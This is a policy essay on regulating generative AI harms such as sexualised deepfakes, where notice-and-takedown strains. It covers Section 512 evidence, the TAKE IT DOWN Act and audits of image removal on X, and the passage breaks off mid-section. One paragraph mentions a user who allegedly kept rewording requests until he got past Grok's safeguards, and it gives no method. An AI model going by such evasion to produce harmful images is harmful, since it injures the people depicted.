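# Governing harmful capabilities of generative AI where content takedown does not fit

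## How notice and takedown works, and why a generative model strains it

Notice and takedown is a legal procedure for getting unlawful material off the internet. Someone complains to an online service about a particular item, such as a post, a video or a link, and the service removes it, either because the law requires it to or because removal protects it from lawsuits. The procedure developed around copyright in the 1990s. Lawmakers have since extended it to other material, including intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them.

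A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Some of what people request is unlawful. Takedown can remove each unlawful result once it is online, but the model can then produce another. Takedown acts on artifacts, which are discrete items that a person can point to and a service can remove, such as images, posts or files. But many complaints about generative AI are ultimately about capabilities, meaning what people can get a model or service to produce or do, whether or not anyone has asked yet.

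### The procedure

The best-known version is Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It gives online services a "safe harbor", or protection from paying damages for their users' copyright infringements, in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies, and points out that a service has no duty to monitor for infringement, so it can wait for a complaint.

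The complaint is a written notice from the copyright owner or their agent to the service's registered contact. It must identify the work and the infringing material, and give the service enough information to find that material, which often means specific web addresses. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and swear under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner. The service must then remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no fixed deadline. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, how quickly a service must act depends on the service, and larger ones should generally move faster.

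Next the service tells the user who posted the material that it has been removed. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has gone to court by then.

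Section 512 also protects a service from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, provided the service handles notification and counter-notice properly. Leaving a disputed item up is therefore riskier for the service than removing it, and senders of wrongful notices can exploit this imbalance. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in a notice or counter-notice owes damages to those injured by the misrepresentation. Compliance is formally voluntary, so a service that ignores notices does not violate section 512, but it loses its protection from liability.

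Few people can start the process. A photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph and can send a notice, but a person who only appears in it usually cannot, as the Copyright Office explains to people who ask about pictures of themselves. That person has to turn to privacy law or the website's own rules.

### What the procedure takes for granted

Notice and takedown works reasonably well when the material exists by the time the complaint arrives, has a location, was made by someone other than the host, and is gone once the host removes it.

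The assumptions about existence and location come from what a notice must contain. The assumption about authorship comes from the safe harbor for hosts, which covers "storage at the direction of a user". The assumption that removal is final was always the weakest of the four. The Copyright Office's answers to common questions address owners who find their work back online, and one possible explanation given there is that they are seeing "a different instance" of infringing material. Section 512 also provides a remedy against the source of the material, by requiring services to adopt a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, but that remedy assumes the source is a user.

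Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act provides a wider immunity in American law and rests on the same assumption about authorship. It protects services from being treated as the publisher of information that another provider supplied, and it requires no takedown in return. It does not cover copyright or federal criminal law. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, observed that courts had extended this immunity from message boards to recommendation algorithms, but never to a service that creates or develops the content itself.

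### When the service makes the item

When the service itself generates the image, a woman who fears that someone will use it to undress her in a holiday photograph cannot send a notice beforehand, because there is no image yet to identify. Once the image exists, it may be in a private chat or on a stranger's phone, where she will never find it. The service is also no longer clearly hosting someone else's work. Deleting the image does not remove the original photograph, the prompt or the model, so someone can make another. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a plaintiff in a lawsuit over Grok, the AI model inside the social network X, says she posted one photograph and Grok published at least six altered versions within two days. Closing the requester's account would stop that person only for a while, and every other user would still have access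 to the same model.

Notice and takedown still fits much AI-generated material. If someone makes an image with one company's tool and uploads it to another company's network, the network is an ordinary host. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, considers a platform's claim to immunity strongest in this situation. Takedown can remove the uploaded image, but it doesn't affect the tool that made it.

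### Does the line between content and capability collapse?

In *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* (Just Security, 2026), Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law and regulation of AI at Oxford, argues that generative models strain notice and takedown. He wrote the article after Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. Cofone starts from an earlier arrangement in which platforms supplied capabilities such as hosting, search and recommendation, while users supplied content. Regulators accordingly could limit what a system can do, for example by excluding material from its training data, or set rules for particular outputs, such as removal and labelling. When a platform's own model generates an image, he argues, the capability is the proximate cause of the content, so removing images and punishing users treats a symptom. Takedown also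 requires more work as the volume of harmful material grows, yet it does not reduce the risk of new material.

He concludes that regulators should act on generation itself. He also sees little value in blocking requests country by country, because an image generated abroad can depict a person in Britain and circulate there within minutes. He argues that the many legitimate uses of image models are a poor defence where the harmful use is both foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it.

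"Collapse" seems slightly too strong. An image and the ability to make images are still different things with different remedies, and Cofone himself wants both addressed. But the habit of assigning the image to the user and the ability to the platform has broken down. His argument is also strongest for the example he chose, sexual images of children. As he says, nobody needs persuading that these are harmful, so regulators can skip the usual debate. He expects similar scrutiny of models that write malicious code or impersonate individuals, where lawful and unlawful requests may look much alike.

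FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, replies that the wrongdoer is the person who asks for the content. It compares X and Grok to printing presses and mobile phones, and wants prosecutors to pursue the individuals who misuse them. FIRE's *Did Grok break the law?* points out that US federal law already forbids sexual abuse material involving actual children, with or without AI, and that people depicted in an image may be able to sue its maker for invasion of privacy or defamation. FIRE argues that broad new rules would chill lawful expression, including much adult nudity that the First Amendment protects. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, similarly wrote that users who make illegal content with it would face the "same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

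Wang and Barocas (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that courts are reluctant to hold the maker of a general-purpose product liable for harms it could not foresee, which is why telephone companies are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyright. The provider had neither induced the infringement nor tailored its service to it, according to the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center adds in its summary of the case that internet access has substantial lawful uses. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter apply the same reasoning to generative advertising tools. They argue that the platform should keep its immunity under section 230 because such a tool works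 the same way whatever the advertiser intends.

The analogy is weakest where the tool writes the offending part. An internet connection carries a pirated film but adds nothing to it. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's advertising software had generated some of the text and images in fraudulent advertisements, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California refused Meta the protection of section 230 for that material. On the same day, the judge upheld the immunity in a companion case, *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements. Together the rulings distinguish generating content from distributing it, but they are weak precedent. Both took the plaintiffs' allegations as given, and *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge dismissed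 *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the question of who is to blame is separated from the question of who can fix the fault. A user can be fully guilty while the operator is still the only party able to stop the next user. In July 2026, xAI sued a user who, the company alleges, kept rewording his requests until he got past Grok's safeguards, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). If that is true, he did wrong, but he also found a fault that somebody else could find. FIRE, which defends the tool, concedes that an operator who knowingly gives substantial assistance may face liability, and a report is one way an operator comes to know. The argument from foreseeability also loses force once the harm is on record.

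### Where one can intervene

People can act at five points between the making of a model and the harm. First, a developer can keep material such as sexual images out of the training data, which makes the model worse at producing it. Second, the developer can withhold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. This matters because people with some technical knowledge can retrain a well-behaved model on pornography, according to an interview in Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026). Third, safeguards around the model can refuse a request or filter a result. Wang and Barocas generally prefer to regulate uses over technology, but they make an exception for filters against intimate images of real people, while admitting that users have so far found ways past them. Fourth, an operator can restrict access by withdrawing a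 feature or closing accounts. xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts. Fifth, social networks, search engines and other hosts can limit the distribution of outputs, which is the only point where takedown operates.

### What faster removal can and cannot do

A formula from queueing theory shows how much depends on that choice. In a system that has settled into a steady state, the average number of items present equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays:

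L = λW

Here L is the number of harmful images online, λ is the number that appear per day, and W is the number of days each stays up. If a service publishes 100 harmful images from its model each day and each comes down after two days, the last two days' images are online at any moment, so L is about 200. The table varies λ and W and assumes, for simplicity, that every image shows a different person.

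| Images per day (λ) | Days online (W) | Online at any time (L) | People depicted in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 300 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 300 |

Faster removal shrinks the stock, and the last column does not move. Only a lower rate of creation changes it. The second and fifth rows have the same 200 images online, so a regulator who counted only what is visible could not tell them apart, although one service has harmed ten times as many people as the other. (Quick removal might discourage some users from asking at all, which would lower λ a little. Images that never leave a private chat do not enter L in the first place.)

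Shrinking the stock of images still helps a lot, because fewer people see each one. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected about half a million records of illegal content that five large platforms removed in 2024. Removal came days to weeks after posting, and in some cases up to a year. In their simulation of how such content spreads through a network of about 10,000 accounts, removal within hours cut exposure sharply compared with no removal, while removal after a couple of weeks made almost no difference. They also warn that rushing removals leads to mistakes.

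They measure W from when the image goes up, but a legal deadline usually starts when the complaint arrives, so it limits only part of W. If the person in the picture takes five days to discover it and the service takes two more to remove it, W is seven days and the stock is 700 images. Even if the service acted on every complaint instantly, 500 images would still be online.

### Four questions

A model can keep a harmful capability however much content is removed, so a procedure for reporting and repairing that capability has to resolve some questions that copyright takedown resolves easily.

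1. Who can report? Under section 512 it is the copyright owner. A person in a synthetic image may own no copyright in anything, and a researcher who finds a hole in a safeguard may not be a victim at all.
2. What gets fixed? Takedown fixes one item at one address. A report about a model could lead to a new filter, a retrained model, a closed account, or just the deletion of the example that came with the complaint.
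3. How does anyone know that the fix worked? Anybody can open a web address and see that the item is gone. Testing a capability means trying many differently worded requests, and a run of refusals does not rule out that the next wording will succeed.
4. What lawful use is lost? A mistaken takedown costs one item, which a counter-notice can restore. A filter that is too broad turns away people with legitimate requests, and section 512 gives them nothing to send, because its counter-notice has to identify material that the service removed.

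## Copyright notices: evidence on abuse, over-removal and automation

Researchers know more about copyright takedown than about most other kinds, largely because many of the notices are public. In 2002 Google began sending copies of complaints about its search results to an archive now called Lumen, and a few other companies later did the same. Anyone can check whether a complaint was sound by looking up the notice, opening the link and comparing the two works. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield did this for two random samples of requests in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016, lightly corrected in 2017), and also interviewed companies that send and receive such requests. The sampled notices date from 2013, so the proportions are more useful today than the totals.

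### Who pays for a mistake

Section 512 protects services that carry data, keep temporary copies, host users' material, or link to it, as search engines do. Notices matter mainly for hosts and search engines.

A service that loses its protection can face damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while the sender of a false notice owes only the losses that the other side can prove. One provider told Urban and colleagues that it was "betting the company" each time it decided a notice was illegitimate. Courts also treat the sender's statement of good faith leniently, asking only whether the sender really believed it. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that senders must first consider fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, parody and teaching, but the test is still what the sender believed.

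Courts have also kept the law tied to individual items. In *Viacom v. YouTube*, an appeals court held that a service loses its protection if it knows of specific infringing items and leaves them up, but not merely because it knows that infringement is common on its site. Another appeals court declined to make the video site Veoh block re-uploads of files it had removed, a duty that copyright owners call "staydown".

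### What services do with the notices

Urban and colleagues interviewed or surveyed 29 online services and six large senders of copyright notices. They began with the copyright contacts of the 100 most visited websites in the United States, then followed referrals, so the group is broad but not statistically representative. They did not interview people whose material was removed, who would probably know most about wrongful removals.

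Most of the 29 services still handled notices by hand. Nine of them received fewer than 100 notices in 2013, and a typical service had one to three people handling notices. At this scale, staff can read a notice and reject it. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. Staff spent most of their time on a few hard cases, and at one large service up to fifteen people might review a single request. Many services still erred on the side of caution, and four said they granted every request.

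Only nine of the 29 had automated the work or gone beyond what the law requires, but they included some of the dominant companies in their fields. One of the nine had received fewer than ten notices a month in about 2009 and was now receiving over a million requests a month. One interviewee said, "At any real volume, the [notice and takedown] process, as written, is impossible." Others of the nine described software that matched claims to files and removed the files, leaving people to review a small remainder.

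### Checking the notices by hand

Between May and October 2013, Lumen received 288,675 notices containing 108,331,663 requests, nearly all of them for Google Web Search. Each request usually covered one link. Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,826 requests and trained law students to examine them. The students opened each link where they could and compared what they found with the work the sender claimed to own. They checked whether the two matched, whether the notice identified both clearly enough to act on, whether the use looked like a possible fair use, and whether the complaint was about copyright at all.

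In 4.2% of requests, the reported material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. A record industry association, acting for the singer Usher, reported a film called *The House of Usher*. An enforcement company acting for the television series *Girls* reported an episode of *New Girl*. These look like errors by keyword-searching software. Other mismatches are harder to explain, such as a Dutch e-book reported as infringing the series *Newsroom*.

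A larger group, 28.4% of requests, had other features that raised questions about their validity. The most common problem, in 10.6% of requests, was a link to a page of search results or something similar, which made it unclear which item the sender meant. In 4.6%, the sender failed to identify the original work. In 7.3%, the targeted material showed signs of fair use, mostly because it was a remix, mashup or cover version. In 2.3%, the request raised matters other than copyright, such as trademarks. Some requests had more than one of these problems.

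To scale the questionable share up to the full set, one multiplies:

0.284 × 108,331,663 ≈ 30.8 million requests

The sampling error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.284 × 0.716 / 1,826), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 28.5 to 33 million. (Urban and colleagues print 30.1 million, but the midpoint of their range, 28.3 to 33.2 million, is 30.8 million.) The plain mismatches scale up to about 4.5 million.

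The 30.8 million figure is better read as the number of requests that someone should have checked before acting than as the number of links Google wrongly removed. Around 70% of the requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where a badly written notice may still have targeted a pirated copy. But the method probably misses some faults. The students could not examine the material in 26% of cases, usually because it was gone, and they then assumed the sender was right unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some that it had refused.

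Nova Southeastern University's post *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the widely reported 30% describes notices to Google, not piracy notices in general. That is correct, and Urban and colleagues give the same warning. They acknowledge gifts from Google and the Sloan Foundation and state that neither funder saw the results before publication. I think the public availability of the notices is a more useful protection against funder influence.

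The second sample came from Google Image Search, where the senders were mostly individuals and small businesses who appeared to write their own notices. Of its 1,732 requests, 70.2% were questionable. One woman had sent more than half the sample, and none of her requests concerned copyright. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%. The faults also differed from those in the first sample. Among the other senders' requests, 15.1% raised doubts about whether copyright was the right basis for the complaint, and 11.6% involved a possible fair use, with over half of these aimed at news sites. In 6.1%, the sender was the person in the photograph, who usually does not own the copyright.

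| | Web Search | Image Search | Image Search without the most active sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in the sample | 1,826 | 1,732 | about 816 |
| Share questionable | 28.4% | 70.2% | 36.8% |
| Requests in the full six months | 108.3 million | 33,409 | about 15,700 |
| Questionable requests, scaled up | 30.8 million | about 23,000 | about 5,800 |

The Image Search totals are somewhat too high, because Google's form asks for up to three links to the same image.

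### Fewer errors per notice, many more notices

In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Karaganis said that "human senders turn out to be even worse on average." The comparison is imperfect because it involves different senders on different services, but an older study is consistent with it. Urban and Laura Quilter's 2006 review of 876 notices from before automation found that 31% raised serious questions about the underlying claim, which suggests that senders were making mistakes at much the same rate before the software arrived.

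Automated and small senders make different kinds of mistake, which affects the remedy. According to the summary in Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, the mistakes in automated notices were mostly failures to identify the works, while small senders mostly had a weak claim. A professional sender's software has a record of who owns the song but not of what is on the page, whereas an individual knows exactly which page is the problem but may be wrong about the law. Web forms ensured that senders supplied a signature and contact details, and services said the forms also discouraged complaints unrelated to copyright. But Google's form did not make senders any better at identifying the material.

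Karaganis objects that automation removes the stage at which a person looks at the material. This matters because, as the table shows, the automated stream had more than a thousand times as many questionable requests as Image Search, even though it had the lowest rate of them.

Sources differ on how many takedown requests Google received in 2009. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* gives fewer than 100 to its search service that year and 345 million in 2014, whereas the 2016 report cites a count of 4,275 notices to Google in 2009. The two may cover different services. Google Search processed more than 5 billion requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. A later count in *Google's Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70M Takedowns per Week* puts the total over the years at nearly 18 billion, more than a third of them from one Dutch company, Link-Busters, which mostly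 reports unauthorised online libraries. TorrentFreak's *Google's Piracy Purge* attributes part of the growth in requests to site blocking and earlier search removals, presumably because pirate sites move to new addresses that senders then have to report.

Spending one minute on each of the 5 billion requests from 2025 would take about 83 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 42,000 people. The largest review team in the interviews had thirty people.

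Services now refuse very few removal requests. Copyright owners asked Microsoft to remove 254.7 million links from Bing's results in the first half of 2026, and it agreed to remove 99.71% of them. These figures count only requests that met the formal requirements, so they leave out some of the worst notices. Even so, a refusal rate of about 0.3% is much lower than the 4.2% of plain mismatches in the 2013 sample. Unless senders to Bing are far more accurate than senders to Google were, Microsoft is probably removing many links by mistake.

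Google did better with image requests, which were fewer, removing 58.8% of the links. But 70.2% of the sampled requests were questionable. If both percentages describe the same requests, at least 29% were questionable and still led to removal.

Senders have also had little reason to clean up their lists. In the 2013 data, one enforcement company, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed the year before. TorrentFreak found that many of the links reported in 2025 had never been in Google's index. Such requests remove nothing, so they do no direct harm to anyone's speech, but they use up capacity that might have gone into checking other requests.

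### Why so few people object

The legal remedy for a mistaken removal is the counter-notice. Only one of the services and senders interviewed saw more than a handful a year. One rightsholder had sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two followed the rightsholder's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites whose operators knew that nobody would sue them there.

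The samples cast doubt on some rightsholders' view that the low number of counter-notices shows their notices are accurate, and the interviews suggest several better explanations. Section 512 does not require search engines to tell website owners that a link has been removed, so many targets never find out. Those who do must give the complainant their name and address to contest the removal. One service described cases in which allegedly abusive former husbands had sent copyright notices about their ex-wives' photographs to obtain a current address. Targets may also fear a lawsuit from a film studio, and they must wait at least ten business days, by which time a news item or a campaign video may no longer matter. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements.

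One service noticed that users generally did not contest notices until the third, when they were about to lose their accounts. So at least some users stay silent because the item is not worth the trouble, not because they agree that they infringed.

Urban and colleagues recommend that senders swear to the substance of their claims, that Congress remove the waiting period, and that victims of false notices be able to recover larger damages more easily. These changes would help people who know about a removal, but would do less for a page owner who doesn't know that a search engine has dropped the page.

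### Deliberate misuse

Nearly every service interviewed described people using notices to harass competitors, settle personal quarrels or silence critics. Nobody knows how common this is, because a notice does not record the sender's motive and a well-formatted false claim looks like any other in a batch of ten thousand. Cases go back to the beginning of the Lumen archive. Google started sending notices to Lumen after the Church of Scientology used copyright complaints to have a critical website removed from Google's search results. In 2004 a court held that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had knowingly misrepresented its copyright claims in an apparent attempt to suppress embarrassing material.

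In the Image Search sample, about 6% of requests from ordinary senders concerned product photographs, and the sender and target were typically in the same line of business. A French theme park wanted pictures removed because they showed its old branding. One service in the interviews had attracted a "copyright troll", a person or firm that uses copyright claims mainly to extract money. The service received masses of worthless notices that seemed designed to make a proper response impossible.

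The woman whose requests dominated the image sample, whom Urban and colleagues call Ella Miller, is a more difficult case. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs and wanted Google to drop links to forum and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. She filed nearly a million requests across Google's services in six months. She marked most of them as other types of legal complaint, but labelled the image requests as copyright notices, although they had nothing to do with copyright.

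By the standards of section 512, this is misuse on a huge scale, and it would have overwhelmed a small service. The sender may also have had a real grievance and used this form because it got results. Another 6.1% of requests from other image senders were about privacy, usually from people who wanted a picture of themselves removed. Better penalties for false notices would discourage companies like Diebold, but they would not give people another way to get pictures of themselves removed.

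### From notices to filters

Large services moved from reading notices to filtering uploads in stages. They first introduced web forms, which software can fill in, and then programmes that handled trusted senders' requests faster. By 2013 members of Google's programme accounted for 95.4% of all requests in the Lumen data. One service in the interviews immediately removed whatever a trusted sender reported, without review. Some hosts let senders delete files themselves, and one enforcement company could do this at eighteen file-hosting services.

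All of these methods still depend on somebody finding the file, but once a service has a first example, hash matching can detect further copies automatically. It computes a short code from the file and looks for other files with the same code, so the service can block every exact copy. Dropbox used it this way to stop users from sharing a file after a copyright complaint. But a slight change to the file, such as different compression or an extra second of silence, produces a different code. Fingerprinting systems like YouTube's Content ID instead describe how a recording sounds or looks, so they can also recognise altered copies. The copyright owner registers a work and chooses whether YouTube blocks matching uploads or leaves them up and pays the owner from the advertising.

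Section 512 requires none of these measures. Services adopted them under pressure from notices and threatened lawsuits, and some came to see filtering as legally safer than relying on takedown. Smaller services, which had heard that Content ID cost tens of millions of dollars or more, feared that filtering would become the expected standard.

Takedown applies to material a user has already published, so the user can dispute the removal of a specific item. A filter may stop the item from appearing at all, and the user's right to object then depends largely on the service's own terms. Filters are also poor at recognizing fair use, because an identical clip can be piracy on one page and criticism on another. However, one service argued that filtering could keep more material up, because it lets the owner and the user negotiate, whereas large numbers of automated notices would simply lead to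 removal. Some large rightsholders said they let fan videos and partial uses through, which benefits fans but leaves the copyright owner to decide what the law permits.

Both techniques need a reference file, which limits their use for generative services, because a newly made image of a person may not match any registered file. A filter on a model has to recognise a kind of content rather than a copy, which is closer to judging fair use than to identifying a song.

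### Who can count the errors

Section 512 does not require services to publish the notices they receive or what they do with them. Urban and colleagues could study Google because it chose to share data, though it left out YouTube. Several services told the researchers that they avoided publishing figures for fear of attracting more notices or a lawsuit.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms above a certain size to give the user reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to send those reasons to a public database that the European Commission runs. Each record shows whether software detected the item and whether software made the decision. Truong and colleagues took their removal times from this database.

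Unlike Lumen, it shows how much of a platform's moderation is automatic, including removals that no outsider asked for. But platforms fill in the records themselves, and a record does not show whether the decision was right. To estimate an error rate, someone would still have to see the removed material and judge it, as the law students did. Lumen at least provides links that may still lead to the material.

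### The rightsholders' case

Copyright owners think takedown removes too little. Some pirate sites copy their content across many domains, or use software that changes the links to a file, so a new link soon replaces one that was removed. Users repost files within hours. Sites in other countries may ignore notices. Cary Sherman, then head of the American record industry's trade association, complained that when Google took down a link, the pirate site would supply a new one and Google would index the same song again. He wanted the removal to cover the song on that site even if the link changed.

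The burden is heavier for individuals. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she spent "countless hours" trying to get her music taken down, mostly without success. Individuals sent only about 0.2% of the requests Google received in 2012. One person can send a great many notices, as Ella Miller did, but few musicians would want to do the same.

On accuracy, the large senders said that they concentrate on sites dedicated to piracy and check more carefully elsewhere. The 2013 data support the claim about targets. The claim about checks is less convincing, given the closed sites and the Dutch e-book.

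I find the argument that takedowns are futile hard to answer, and it applies with more force to generative AI. A site that automatically replaces its links is the closest copyright parallel to a model that produces a new image on request, because each removal succeeds but the supply continues. But it doesn't follow that a stronger remedy can do without review. One rightsholder in the interviews suggested a compromise in which only exact copies would be blocked automatically and users would have an easy way to object and get their material back. That would miss altered files, but it would limit automatic blocking to the cases where software is least likely to be wrong.

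### Failure patterns to check for

The copyright record suggests some specific things to look for when the complaint is about a model.

1. False reports cost the sender little, while refusing one puts the operator at risk. An operator in that position will tend to restrict first, and with a model the restriction may fall on every user.
2. People use the wrong procedure because the right one is missing. Copyright reports about intimate images are an example. A high share of invalid reports may therefore say as much about the available forms as about the people filling them in.
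3. Volume removes human review. This can happen even if each report is cheap to check and most are sound, and machine-written flaw reports could have the same effect on a developer's security team.
4. Few appeals pass for few mistakes. It matters whether the people who lost something know about it, and whether they can object without exposing themselves.
5. The operator closes the complaint and the source keeps producing. A count of completed removals cannot detect this, so someone has to test whether the harm recurs.
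6. A filter takes over from the complaint procedure, and the procedure's safeguards do not carry over to it.
7. Outsiders can see how many actions an operator took but not the material it acted on, which leaves them unable to estimate how often it was wrong.

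## Intimate images: the 48-hour removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Some of the people who misused Google's copyright form only wanted a picture of themselves removed. Until 2025, no federal law required a website to take down a nude picture posted without the subject's consent, and a copyright notice could help only if the subject owned the copyright. Congress created such a requirement with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025.

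The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images, often called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026. On the same day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests.

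The Act also punishes threats to publish such images, but the removal duty applies only after someone publishes one. Making a fake nude and keeping it, without threatening anyone, is not a crime under the Act, and the person depicted has no published image to report.

### What platforms must do

The removal duty falls on "covered platforms". These are public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, such as social networks, messaging apps and games. The term also covers any service that publishes, hosts or makes available NCII in the regular course of its business, including "revenge porn" sites. Internet access providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mostly carry material they select themselves, such as a newspaper site with a comments section.

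A removal request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. the signature of the person depicted, or of someone authorised to act for them;
2. an identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, including any relevant information that would help the platform decide;
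4. contact details.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. By the same deadline, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), lists this duty among the parts of the law that remain uncertain. A platform that fails to comply may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation. Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, so the person in the image cannot sue the platform under it.

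The procedure resembles copyright takedown, but it differs in most of the details that determine how people use it.

| | Copyright notice (section 512) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can send it | Copyright owner or agent | Person depicted or authorised person |
| Oath | Authority to act, under penalty of perjury | None |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Copies elsewhere on the service | Sender must identify them | Platform must make reasonable efforts to find known identical ones |
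| If the service ignores it | It loses its protection from lawsuits | The FTC can seek penalties |
| If the sender knowingly lies | Sender owes damages | No penalty in the Act |
| If the user who posted it objects | Counter-notice, then restoration after 10–14 business days | No procedure |

The Act protects a platform from liability for removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the facts made unlawful publication "apparent". If a platform doubts a request but sees a 1% chance that leaving the image up will lead to the full $53,088 penalty, the expected cost is about $531, which is probably far more than it earns from one picture. A wrongful removal usually costs it nothing. The "apparent" condition ought to stop platforms from removing images without looking at them, but a court would consider it only if a user sued over a removal.

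The Act's criminal offences against adults do not cover images on a matter of public concern or anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The removal duty has no such exclusions, so a platform may have to remove a picture even if publishing it was not a crime.

### An audit of X before the Act

In 2024, Li Qiwei, a doctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, led two studies of how well removal worked without such a law. For the first, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They created pictures of five fictional women, checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person, and posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts. They waited at least ten days before reporting any, to give X a chance to find the images itself, but all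 50 were still up.

The researchers posed as the women and reported half of the images as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group during the next three weeks and did not penalize the accounts that had posted them.

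X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, since all the copies of one woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other. The 25 removals are therefore not independent, and it is safer to count the ten posting accounts. If five of those accounts were going to lose their images regardless of how they were reported, the chance that all five would be in the copyright group is 1 in 252, so luck is still a poor explanation.

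The reason for the difference is less certain. In Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Li says that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". This is the most likely explanation, but the two groups differed in other ways. The copyright reports contained more text and were filed a week later. Unlike the copyright form, X's nudity form also asked for official identification, and a fictional woman has no genuine document. The audit covered one platform, and the images averaged only about eight views, so X might have treated a widely shared picture of a real person differently.

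X accepted all 25 of the audit's copyright claims, even though the women pictured did not exist and a purely AI-generated picture probably has no copyright owner under American law. Legal pressure got the images removed quickly, but it evidently did not make X check whether the claims were true.

### The 4% figure

In the second study, *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched Lumen, the archive of takedown notices, for copyright complaints containing terms such as "revenge porn" and "sextortion", and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Over several weeks in August and September 2024, they checked every day whether the reported pages were still online and whether Google still listed them. Only 4% of the pages disappeared within 48 hours of the complaint, and more than half were still up after 61 days. Google dropped about 10% of the links within 48 hours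 and almost all by the end.

The 4% figure is better evidence of how long reported pages stay available than of how many websites promptly obey a removal notice. Most of these complaints went to Google, and the researchers could not see whether anyone had also written to the website. Some people turn to Google only after a website has refused, and might never have complained to Google if the website had removed the picture at once, so the sample probably contains too many uncooperative websites. The method also counted a page as still up if the page remained after the image was gone.

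The study also provides little evidence about AI fakes. Of the 1,564 complaints whose links the researchers followed, 1,514 concerned commercial material, typically from performers whose paid content had leaked, and only 50 concerned private images. People depicted in AI fakes often have no copyright to assert, so many could not properly have sent such a complaint.

In the study's longer dataset, from 2012 to 2024, the websites that people reported most often for private images were small ones. Li and colleagues also note that many websites operate from outside the United States, where American copyright notices have little force. FTC penalties would presumably have little force there too. The Act may therefore work best on large platforms, which were not the sites reported most often.

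### Why hash matching finds copies but not new images

The Act's duty to look for copies addresses a problem the researchers noticed while preparing their audit of X. When they reported one of two identical pictures for copyright infringement, X removed only the reported copy, even if the same account had posted both.

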